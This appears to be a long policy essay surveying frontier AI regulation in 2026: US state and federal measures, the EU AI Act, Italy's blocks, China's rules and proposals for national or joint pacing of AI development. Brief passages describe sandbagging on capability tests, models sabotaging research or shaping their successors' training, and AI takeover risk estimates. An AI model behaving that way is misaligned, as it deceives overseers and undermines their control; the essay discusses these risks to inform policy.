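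In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, and they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not intend the pact to replace state, federal or international action. These legislators wrote the three strongest state laws, but they had to ask for pacing because none of those laws lets a state require it.

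### Federal policy after Claude Mythos Preview

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration became more willing to intervene in 2026, mainly because of hacking.

In April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Singer (2026) wrote in May, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that the treasury secretary had warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. The June order against two Anthropic models and the staged launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed. The order ended with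 Anthropic's promise of federal testing before release.

These interventions affected access to models and delayed their release, which none of the three state laws can do. The interventions also depended on officials' judgement in each case. Congress has not required federal testing before release or specified what result should keep a model off the market. Singer describes the tests as nascent and largely unstandardised in both the United States and China, and notes that models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. A model could therefore pass the tests before release and become dangerous later.

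US Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats as his concern. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The main dispute is over who should run those tests. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

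Such a law would be the first in the United States to let officials block a frontier model on safety grounds. Reuters' sources described a power over release, so a company could presumably still train a blocked model further and use it for research. Proposals from outside government for mandatory pacing include limits on training itself.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Congress can do this, through what is called *pre-emption*, wherever it has the power to legislate. The administration has wanted such an override for some time, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

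A narrower version appeared in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the pre-emption would cover laws on AI development, which probably include the three frontier laws. California's SB 53 already provides that it gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, and even without pre-emption the state may let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule.

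The midterm elections have made the outcome harder to predict. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow, but that differences between states will remain. Any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. California's law is already in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January, but federal restraint will remain improvised until a bill passes.

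### Data centres

Many Americans have voted against data centres, where companies train and run AI. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B, which lists electricity bills, water use and air pollution as the opponents' main complaints.

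These votes can block a particular data centre, so they act on hardware, the earliest point of control. Their effect on frontier AI is indirect, because a company that loses a site in one town can look for another and keep training in the data centres it already has. If enough places refuse, building will become slower and more expensive. But the voters were not trying to limit what models can do. A company could meet most of their objections by building a cleaner, quieter data centre and paying for its power, and could still train the same model there.

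One federal bill connects data centres with safeguards abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would halt construction of new AI data centres until the United States has national safeguards on matters such as safety, jobs and the environment. It would also bar exports of advanced chips and other computing hardware to countries without comparable protections.

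The bill, which Congress has not passed, is a conditional measure because other governments could gain access to American hardware by regulating AI at home. It would also keep developers from moving their new data centres to a country with looser rules. It would put less pressure on China than on other countries, since China already faces American chip controls and is building its own supply. The bill would limit the growth of computing power, but existing data centres could continue to train models.

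### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to give companies one set of rules across the single market. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT's release.

Since August 2, 2025, companies that place a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, give other firms the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation and information-sharing duties unless the model poses *systemic risk*.

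The act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American state threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model in this class must test it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

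A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it define in advance which risks they will accept and promise to proceed with development or release only if the risks stay within those limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As written, the code goes further than SB 53, because a signatory should stop development as well as release if the risks exceed its limits. The companies still choose their own limits, within what the Commission will tolerate.

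The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is enough to affect whether it launches a model.

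These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how readily the Commission will use them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can withdraw a model only from the EU market. A company based in California could keep a new model out of Europe and still sell it elsewhere, as several have done temporarily with individual products. The act can therefore delay a model's arrival in Europe, but it can slow frontier development only if companies consider the European market too valuable to give up.

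### Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

National regulators can act faster under older laws. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A leak had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details ten days earlier. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model, and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

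The service returned on April 28, after a four-week block, once OpenAI had explained its use of data more clearly, added an age check and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the order, remained available in most of the world. The order affected which personal data OpenAI could use in training, but it set no limit on the size or ability of the next model.

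In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app also disappeared from Italian app stores. By then DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so people in Italy could still run it without sending data to China. DeepSeek continued to develop new models, including V4-Pro.

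## The view that domestic caution gives every country more time

Abiri and Huang, law professors at two Chinese universities, saw a respite in China's 2023 rules. Restraint on AI would then be a by-product of domestic control, because a country that slows down for its own political reasons gives its rivals less reason to hurry and more time to regulate.

### The argument in five steps

1. The Interim Measures make it costly and legally risky to offer generative AI in China (a legal reading).
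2. Chinese regulators know this and accept the delay, because they put political stability ahead of rapid growth (a legal reading, with an inference about motives).
3. Chinese companies respond by developing and launching models more slowly (a prediction).
4. Other countries see this and feel less pressure to race (a prediction).
5. Their governments can then afford caution, and use the time to regulate (a prediction).

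In 2023 lawyers could check only the legal readings.

### Why the rules looked like a brake

The claim about legal risk depends on whether Chinese law judges providers by their results or only by their effort. The Measures require providers to take "effective measures" to make output more accurate, and Abiri and Huang say that Chinese officials usually judge effectiveness by the outcome. They cite the law on noise pollution, which requires anyone who makes noise to take effective measures to reduce it. The Measures also contain no clause excusing a company that took reasonable care.

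The Personal Information Protection Law, which sets some of the penalties, allows fines of up to 1 million yuan for a company that refuses to correct a violation and up to 100,000 yuan for each manager responsible. No developer can foresee everything its model will write, so a cautious developer has reason to test longer and launch later.

The Measures also cover a wide range of services. In Chinese law "the public" can include businesses and research institutes, as long as the provider has not decided in advance who its users will be. On this reading, the Measures could cover a foreign developer that reaches Chinese users only through another company's product. Abiri and Huang suggest that regulators wanted to reduce reliance on foreign platforms and make room for domestic ones, as happened after China blocked Google and YouTube. That aim fits poorly with a plan to slow AI, because a protected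 home market helps Chinese developers.

Their evidence that regulators accepted the delay comes from broader policy trends. At a 2018 Politburo study session on AI, Xi Jinping called for research on its legal and ethical implications but did not mention preventing and controlling risk. By 2023 the Politburo was stressing the need to avoid the risks of generative AI while still using it for growth. Chinese regulators had already made a similar shift with internet platforms, live streaming and digital finance, first tolerating companies that tested the limits of the law, then moving to prevention as the political stakes rose.

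Regulators had also heard about the possible drawbacks of caution. Wang Liming, a prominent civil lawyer who helped draft China's civil code, warned that strict liability would hinder the technology. He proposed reducing providers' liability for flaws that nobody could yet avoid, as the law does for some medical harm. By contrast, the criminal lawyer Liu Yanhong feared that chatbots could produce false information that escaped monitoring and led to unrest. Abiri and Huang place scholars like her closer to the government's position.

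This makes it plausible that officials accepted some delay but does not show that delay was their aim. Abiri (2025) acknowledges in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that policymaking in Beijing is opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from public statements and successive versions of the rules.

### How caution in one country could help another

In early 2023, many Americans who opposed slowing AI development argued that rivals would carry on. The commentator Scott Galloway wrote that "China, Russia, and North Korea won't pause", and the Pentagon's chief information officer made the same point about adversaries in general. If every government reasons this way, developers compete on speed and neglect safety, which Abiri and Huang call a "race to the bottom". A visible slowdown in China would undercut this argument. For example, an American legislator who wanted models tested before release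 could better answer the objection that China would release untested ones in the meantime.

The view requires very little of governments. The slowdown can start without a treaty or any Chinese promise that others would have to trust. The Chinese and American governments can also have different motives. Beijing may worry about dissent while Washington worries about biological weapons. Abiri and Huang want other countries to learn from China's caution and use the time it provides, not to copy its censorship.

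They nevertheless call for an international framework to bring national rules closer together and reduce the risk that one country's AI harms others. Their comparison with China's zero-COVID policy shows why the respite might not last without such a framework. Beijing treated strict precaution against the virus as a political principle, and when it changed the principle, the precautions soon ended. China's rules on chatbots could loosen just as quickly, and other governments would have no agreement to hold it to.

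Self-interest could also lead countries to restrain dangerous capabilities more directly. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each adopt AI safety standards "purely out of national self-interest", as they have for medicines and aircraft. Before deploying a system, developers would need quantitative evidence that they could control it. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tegmark defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, the standards would cover development too. He expects regulators to confer afterwards, harmonise their standards to make exporting easier, and press the rest of the world to follow.

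Tegmark's standards would limit AI capabilities directly, but his proposal works only if both governments come to believe they could lose control of AGI. Abiri and Huang's argument is based on a fear the Chinese government already has, which is political instability.

### Toner, Xiao and Ding on the fear of China

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding also argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind, but for a different reason. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a notice from CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown University, summarises their argument that fears of regulation handing the lead to China are overblown because Chinese developers lag behind and rely heavily on American research.

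They were answering people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China to get ahead. Chinese researchers told the three that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Among the Chinese models the three studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. They also warned against trusting impressive numbers. The Chinese model WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but the count was inflated because WuDao combined the predictions of several models.

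Censorship added to these difficulties. Developers had only crude ways to control a model's output, so making answers safer also made them less useful, and possible penalties in China pushed developers towards safety. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The three authors thought the draft rules of April 2023 could seriously impede Chinese companies, but they were writing before regulators published the milder final text.

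The two arguments differ on what creates room for caution. Abiri and Huang attribute it to a Chinese government decision, and it would shrink if the government reversed that decision. Toner, Xiao and Ding rely on an American lead with several causes, including chips, borrowed research and a weak Chinese economy. Their argument could still hold if China repealed its AI rules, but it is more vulnerable to Chinese progress. AI Futures Project estimates that the lead is now only months, so the original claim that China trailed by years no longer holds.

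Abiri and Huang think a slower China would relieve the pressure on other countries. Toner, Xiao and Ding expect influence to run the other way. They compare Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did. They wanted American legislation on the harms of AI, not a worldwide slowdown, and they thought carefully designed rules need not obstruct innovation.

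*How China's New AI Rules Could Affect U.S. Companies* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that Chinese companies face heavy regulation and would probably remain competitive, so American companies could bear some regulation too. If the rules failed to slow Chinese developers, Sheehan's argument is stronger, but Abiri and Huang's fails because other countries would gain no extra time.

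### The objection from the softened rules

The final text of the Measures is softer than the draft, which counts against Abiri and Huang's view. A government that wanted to slow AI would have had little reason to exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public.

Abiri and Huang interpret these changes as a sign that regulators had become more selective, not less cautious. After listening to critics, officials concentrated on what they saw as political risks. A service like ChatGPT would need a security assessment, while a tool that only plans holidays might not. Abiri and Huang compare this to the risk-based approach of the EU's draft AI Act. They add that some duties grew, with Article 4 now applying to users as well as providers and Article 9 holding providers to the existing obligations of online content producers.

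Other evidence supports the claim that the caution was political. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* notes that public chatbots need an official security review, whereas companies may check for themselves whether their systems discriminate. But Abiri and Huang's argument depends on regulators slowing development, and their answer doesn't show this, because officials can be strict about what chatbots tell the public while being generous to the companies that train the underlying models.

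The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023) that the government was "actively seeking to bolster" the industry. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that investors and officials also read Chinese laws as signals of where policy is moving, so an omission can matter as much as a rule. In 2015, a draft law threatened the offshore structures through which Chinese internet companies raise foreign capital. The final law, passed in 2019, left those provisions out, and many investors concluded that the government would tolerate the structures. By the same logic, the deletions of 2023 encouraged AI companies to go ahead.

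Zhang also explains why Beijing would avoid strict rules. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. China's economy was slumping in 2023, and American chip controls had sharpened the rivalry. She expected lenient rules to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If foreign governments agree with her, China's regulation gives them a reason to speed up their own AI development.

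Even a real slowdown might not last. Jordan Schneider, a China analyst quoted by Henshall, expected Chinese companies to keep winning leniency whenever they could show they were falling behind. Delays caused by the rules would therefore strengthen the companies' case for relaxing them.

Abiri has since moved towards Zhang's reading, and cites her. In a 2025 article, he argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He finds a version of this belief in Beijing, and now sees the changes of July 2023 as a way to avoid slowing development while keeping control of content. He still rejects the American picture of an unregulated China.

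Abiri still thinks that countries can safely be cautious, but his reasons no longer depend on a Chinese slowdown. He argues that rivals catch up within months, so speed gives no lasting lead, and that racing makes every country less secure because dangerous capabilities spread. He also argues that well-designed rules need not slow companies down. Much of his evidence comes from other industries. For example, a British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

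If he is right about well-designed rules, governments have less reason to fear regulating alone. But rules that slow developers only a little also give other countries little extra time, so this defence of regulation weakens the case for the respite he and Huang described in 2023.

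## The view that one country should slow first

Abiri and Huang described a slowdown that Beijing might cause while pursuing its own political aims. Other writers want the leading country to slow its developers on purpose and then bring its rivals in. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, sets out a detailed version of this plan. The group mainly wants to reduce the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take power from people. It would prefer the United States and China to act together, but thinks starting with domestic regulation and extending it abroad later may be good in practice.

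The group spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative. It offers four options, ordered from the easiest to carry out to the one that would work best if carried out competently. A government could adopt them roughly in that order, though it should choose only one of the second and third.

### A pause on training

The simplest option is a temporary pause that also covers models the public never sees. The government sets a minimum share of computing power that each company must use to run finished models for outside customers. For a pause, that share is 100%, so any chip that isn't serving a customer must stand idle. The company keeps its revenue, and inspection is fairly easy because every training run is a violation.

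A company could still prepare for the end of the pause while obeying the rule. It could generate and store training data, and its engineers could keep making models more efficient, so that the same chips would do more work later. If it also kept buying chips, its first training run after the pause might be far larger than its last one before.

The pause would also stop safety research that needs a lot of computing power. An exemption for such research would help, but inspectors would then have to tell it apart from work that makes models more capable. AI Futures Project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. It would skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seem far away.

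### Fixed shares of computing power

Under the second option, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could use the remaining 5% as it liked, so a company with a million chips would have 50,000 left for making its models more capable.

Outside auditors would work inside the company, with roughly the access of a trusted employee, and check how it used its computing power. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

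A developer could get around the customer share by selling computing time to a friendly firm, letting that firm use the model to produce training data, and then buying the data back. Although the chips would have served an outside customer, the work would have been research. The group would close this gap by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

The group relies on publication for the safety share because it doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from other research. Much work mixes the two, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. A company that has to publish its code and results gains little by using this share to improve its products, because it pays the whole cost and its competitors get the same benefit.

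But a company that must publish everything may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make them less informative about its actual models. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, allowing approved exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and raising the share once the arrangement produces safety results without much other progress. In its forecasts, the group assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power.

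A percentage limit also does not cap the total computing power used for research. A company that held its research share at 10% while quadrupling its stock of chips would have four times as much computing power for research. The group wants the government to measure what the models can do and adjust the percentages accordingly. Companies might respond by *sandbagging*, which means training their models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which tends to reveal hidden ability, and by searching the company's research records.

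### Older models for AI research

The third option would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. They could offer a model finished in January to customers at once but could not use it to help build its successor until October.

The faster AI improves, the more this rule holds a company back. If models became twice as useful for research every nine months, the company would be using a model half as useful as its best one. If their usefulness doubled every month, the permitted model would be only 1/512 as useful as the best. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule because they expect it to change little.

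Compared with fixed shares, the delay would allow faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones, where the group thinks time is worth more. It would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. The public would be able to use each model before the company used it to do research, so outsiders could discover its abilities first.

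To enforce the rule, auditors have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Fixing a bug in general software would be allowed, while fixing one in a training program probably would not. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but companies could use each one to mislabel forbidden work. Companies could also dispute when training ended, because developers often keep refining a model after its release.

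### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project considers the fourth option the best in principle. Several independent assessors, again with the same access as employees, would each estimate the probability that a company's operations will cause an irreversible disaster during a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a maximum. The risk has to be estimated in advance because nobody can learn from such a disaster afterwards.

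As an example, the group considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. It supposes that this period would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover. With a ceiling, the United States might reduce the risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China. The group puts the ceiling at roughly 1% per company per month, assuming three leading companies.

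The 40% follows if the period lasts 17 months. Three companies over 17 months make 51 company-months, each with a 99% chance of passing without disaster. If the monthly risks are independent, the chance that all 51 pass safely is 0.99^51, or about 60%, and the risk is

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40.

By the same method, a 75% risk over 18 months is about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

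The total risk depends heavily on how long the period lasts. Seventeen months is slightly shorter than the group's figure for full speed, and regulation is meant to lengthen the period. If it lasted 30 months, a ceiling of 1% would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the ceiling to just under 0.6%. A monthly ceiling therefore needs an estimate of how many months it will apply. The group adds that the early months would probably be safer than average, so the ceiling for later months would have to be higher.

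Even 1% is an extraordinary risk to permit. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is nearly 14,000 times that rate, and the outcome might include human extinction. The group acknowledges this but still thinks companies might find the limit extremely hard to meet.

A risk ceiling has an advantage over the other options because it rewards precautions other than delay. A company could lower its risk score by choosing a less efficient but safer design, monitoring its models more closely, or giving a named person the authority to switch one off. A company that caught a model trying to influence its successor's training would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a limit on computing power would only make the company continue more slowly.

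The ceiling is also the easiest option to abuse. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove because each estimate is a matter of judgement. Limits on computing power are harder to abuse because they apply to all companies alike, and an auditor who ignores a violation is easier to catch. Assessors might also overlook the chance that a rival steals the model. A company that only has to keep this month's risk low also has little reason to fund long-term safety research. Still, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, finds this option the most interesting of the four and sees a minimum share for safety as a possible addition.

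### Why slow down if China does not

An American pause would also slow Chinese companies, to the extent that they learn from American models and methods. *America First*, a commentary on the debate, concludes that a slower American frontier would probably also slow the developers of open models, because they have less computing power and trail the frontier by only months.

AI Futures Project also argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined foreign state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might obtain it almost as soon as they do. A company that held back capabilities while rapidly improving its security might end up with a larger lead at the capability level that matters. This works only if companies use the time to improve security, which none of the four options directly requires.

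The decision would also be reversible. The group thinks the American lead leaves room to slow down for a while, and the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. To do so in time, the government would need to know how advanced Chinese developers' models were, including unreleased ones. If China adopted similar regulation, the two countries would have parallel restraints without a treaty. If China refused at first but later reconsidered, American officials would already have experience auditing companies and measuring models.

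Some people go further and argue that whoever stops may benefit even from stopping alone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Zvi quotes, denies that the leading companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, which is how the race is usually described. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a leading company, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. He says this conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. In August, Zvi did not yet agree with him, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

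The policy analyst Samuel Hammond makes a more practical case for starting at home. He argues that American companies feel trapped in a race more with one another than with China. He proposes a consortium of companies, with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, that would pay for outside evaluations, set standards and enforce coordinated delays.

AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin once AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start now. Some think it would clearly help, while others think it would help slightly or make no difference. An early start sets a precedent and gives officials practice, but it may use up part of the lead before the most dangerous period. All the members support immediate trials, for example with a safety share of 5 to 20%.

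The group believes that the US government could impose pacing today with almost no preparation, though it grants that some measures may need Congress. That is optimistic, because no federal statute provides for limits on training or fixed shares of computing power. The president could try emergency powers, but the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the main law on economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs, and judges might be just as sceptical of using it to ration chips. Auditing is also a difficulty, because although the evaluation group METR already has employee-level access at Anthropic, the company could withdraw its consent once an audit threatened to stop a training run.

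IFP, the think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, also wants to prepare, but it wants the government to avoid measures that systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. It would therefore also lengthen the American lead to give the United States more time to deal with the risks. To do this, it would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment and act against distillation. Those controls could make a later agreement harder to reach if Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold China down.

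### Karnofsky, PauseAI and Sanders

Support for an American halt without foreign guarantees predates the 2026 proposals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the whole world would pause. He also considered a narrower case in which Congress banned training runs larger than those behind the best existing models until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought this would probably be good even with no progress on international enforcement, fairly weak enforcement at home, and no limits on better chips or algorithms. Other countries would see how seriously the United States took the danger, and he hoped this would lead to stronger measures later. Karnofsky had very low confidence in this judgement. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had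 a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

He thought a pause would be bad if it relied instead on executive orders that the next administration would probably cancel, was patchily enforced, and had no effect on hardware or algorithms. Developers could then resume with better tools and in a more intense race. By this standard, it matters a great deal whether Congress or the White House acts, and the American interventions of 2026 came from the executive branch.

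The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty, but says that individual countries "can and should" act immediately. It singles out the United States, or California alone, because nearly all the leading companies are there. Its proposal would bar training general models more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. This covers any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Developers passed GPT-4's level long ago, so the rule would now block nearly every new frontier model.

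PauseAI also says that nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue. This is compatible with one country pausing first if the pause is temporary and serves as a first step. The head of PauseAI's American sister organisation adds the moral argument that each developer and government should refrain from building dangerous systems whatever the others do.

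The closest proposal to this in Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The end of the pause would not depend on what other countries had done. A month earlier, Sanders had asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop voluntarily, and reminded them that each company had once promised to halt development under certain conditions. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

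### Laws that wait for an international body

A country can also pass a restriction now and tie it to what happens abroad. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim called on every country to immediately pass a law that would take effect in 2025. From then on, nobody could train or deploy a system larger than GPT-4 without a review by an international body that had the power to reject it. If no such body existed, all systems larger than GPT-4 would be banned.

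Developers can normally continue if negotiations fail, but Manheim's law would require them to stop until governments agreed on who could let them continue. A company that wanted to train a larger model would have good reason to lobby for an international regulator, and governments would have a deadline.

Manheim did not want one country to halt alone. He thought such a halt was "not credible without assurances", would probably fail to end the race, and would favour the least responsible developers. But he insisted that governments should build up their own powers without waiting for international consensus. He said they should register large training runs, monitor how people use the models, and clarify which existing laws let them ban a model. Astral Codex Ten reports that he would reserve hostile steps, such as limits on chip exports, for countries that neither cooperated nor regulated.

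The weak point is the fixed date, because a country that passed the law while others did not would have to halt unilaterally, which Manheim rejected. Legislators could avoid this by starting the ban only after certain other countries had passed equivalent laws, as many treaties take effect only after enough states have ratified them. No country would then have to stop alone, but each could wait for the others, and the ban might never start. In either version, a legislature could postpone or repeal the law before the ban began. Neither the United States nor China had such a ban by the end of 2025.

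The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, which officials would adjust to China's behaviour, would restrain American companies somewhat from the first day. This avoids a sudden halt, but officials would need much better information about Chinese developers than they would under a law that depends only on whether an international body exists.

### From national pacing to an agreement

The same four options could serve in an international agreement, according to AI Futures Project, but several things would change.

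| | The United States alone | With China and others |
|---|---|---|
| Time gained | About a year at most | Years, possibly decades |
| Who must agree | The US government, including Congress for some measures | At least one rival government as well |
| A pause without preparation | All computing power serves customers | Countries may have to switch off most of their AI chips |
| What companies publish | Safety research | Possibly all AI research |
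| Main danger when it ends | A smaller lead | A sudden surge, using chips built up in the meantime |

An unprepared international pause has to be cruder because neither government could quickly confirm that the other's data centres were only serving customers, and it is easier to check that a chip is switched off. Publishing all research would help each side to see what the other was doing, but if the United States did it alone, it would give its methods to its rivals and get nothing in return. An agreement would also give governments time to develop the risk ceiling, which needs experienced assessors. Because it would cover the trailing countries as well, officials would have a better idea of what level of risk they could achieve.

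AI Futures Project had already described such an agreement in detail in *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), they reach a verified deal to slow down, share research openly and spread the benefits of AI widely, and the economy might still double every year. Both governments track AI chips so that neither can cheat. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a term that limits the growth of computing power and robots to a factor of four per year. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", to keep either side from racing ahead with its accumulated chips if the deal collapses.

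*AI 2040* puts the deal before serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* puts regulation first, mainly because Washington can begin without waiting for Beijing. AI Futures Project is not committed to ten years either, and said in a discussion of the scenario that a much longer pause, which it calls Plan S, might even be better.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan for the deal explains at length how governments would see all use of computing power, but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. Experience with national pacing could help fill that gap, since American officials would already have had to define AI research, set percentages and choose assessors. China would still have to accept those definitions or negotiate new ones.

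Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes a bargaining problem that national experience would do less to solve. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. If the United States slowed first and its lead shrank, it would have to give up less in a deal, but it would also have less to offer China.

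## The view that slowing alone fails

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to slow down before China has agreed to anything. Two camps reject this plan because they think a country that slows alone gives up a great deal and makes the world little safer. One camp wants the leading companies and countries to slow down together, and the other wants the United States to stay ahead.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms in June 2026

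Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 4, 2026) gives the most exact conditions for a joint slowdown. By May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. If the trend continued, Claude might eventually design and train its own successor, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so safety research and public institutions could catch up.

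A pause would require well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic "expected" that it would slow down or pause if the means of checking existed and other frontier developers verifiably did so too. This is a forecast of its own behaviour, and it depends on a verification system that nobody has built.

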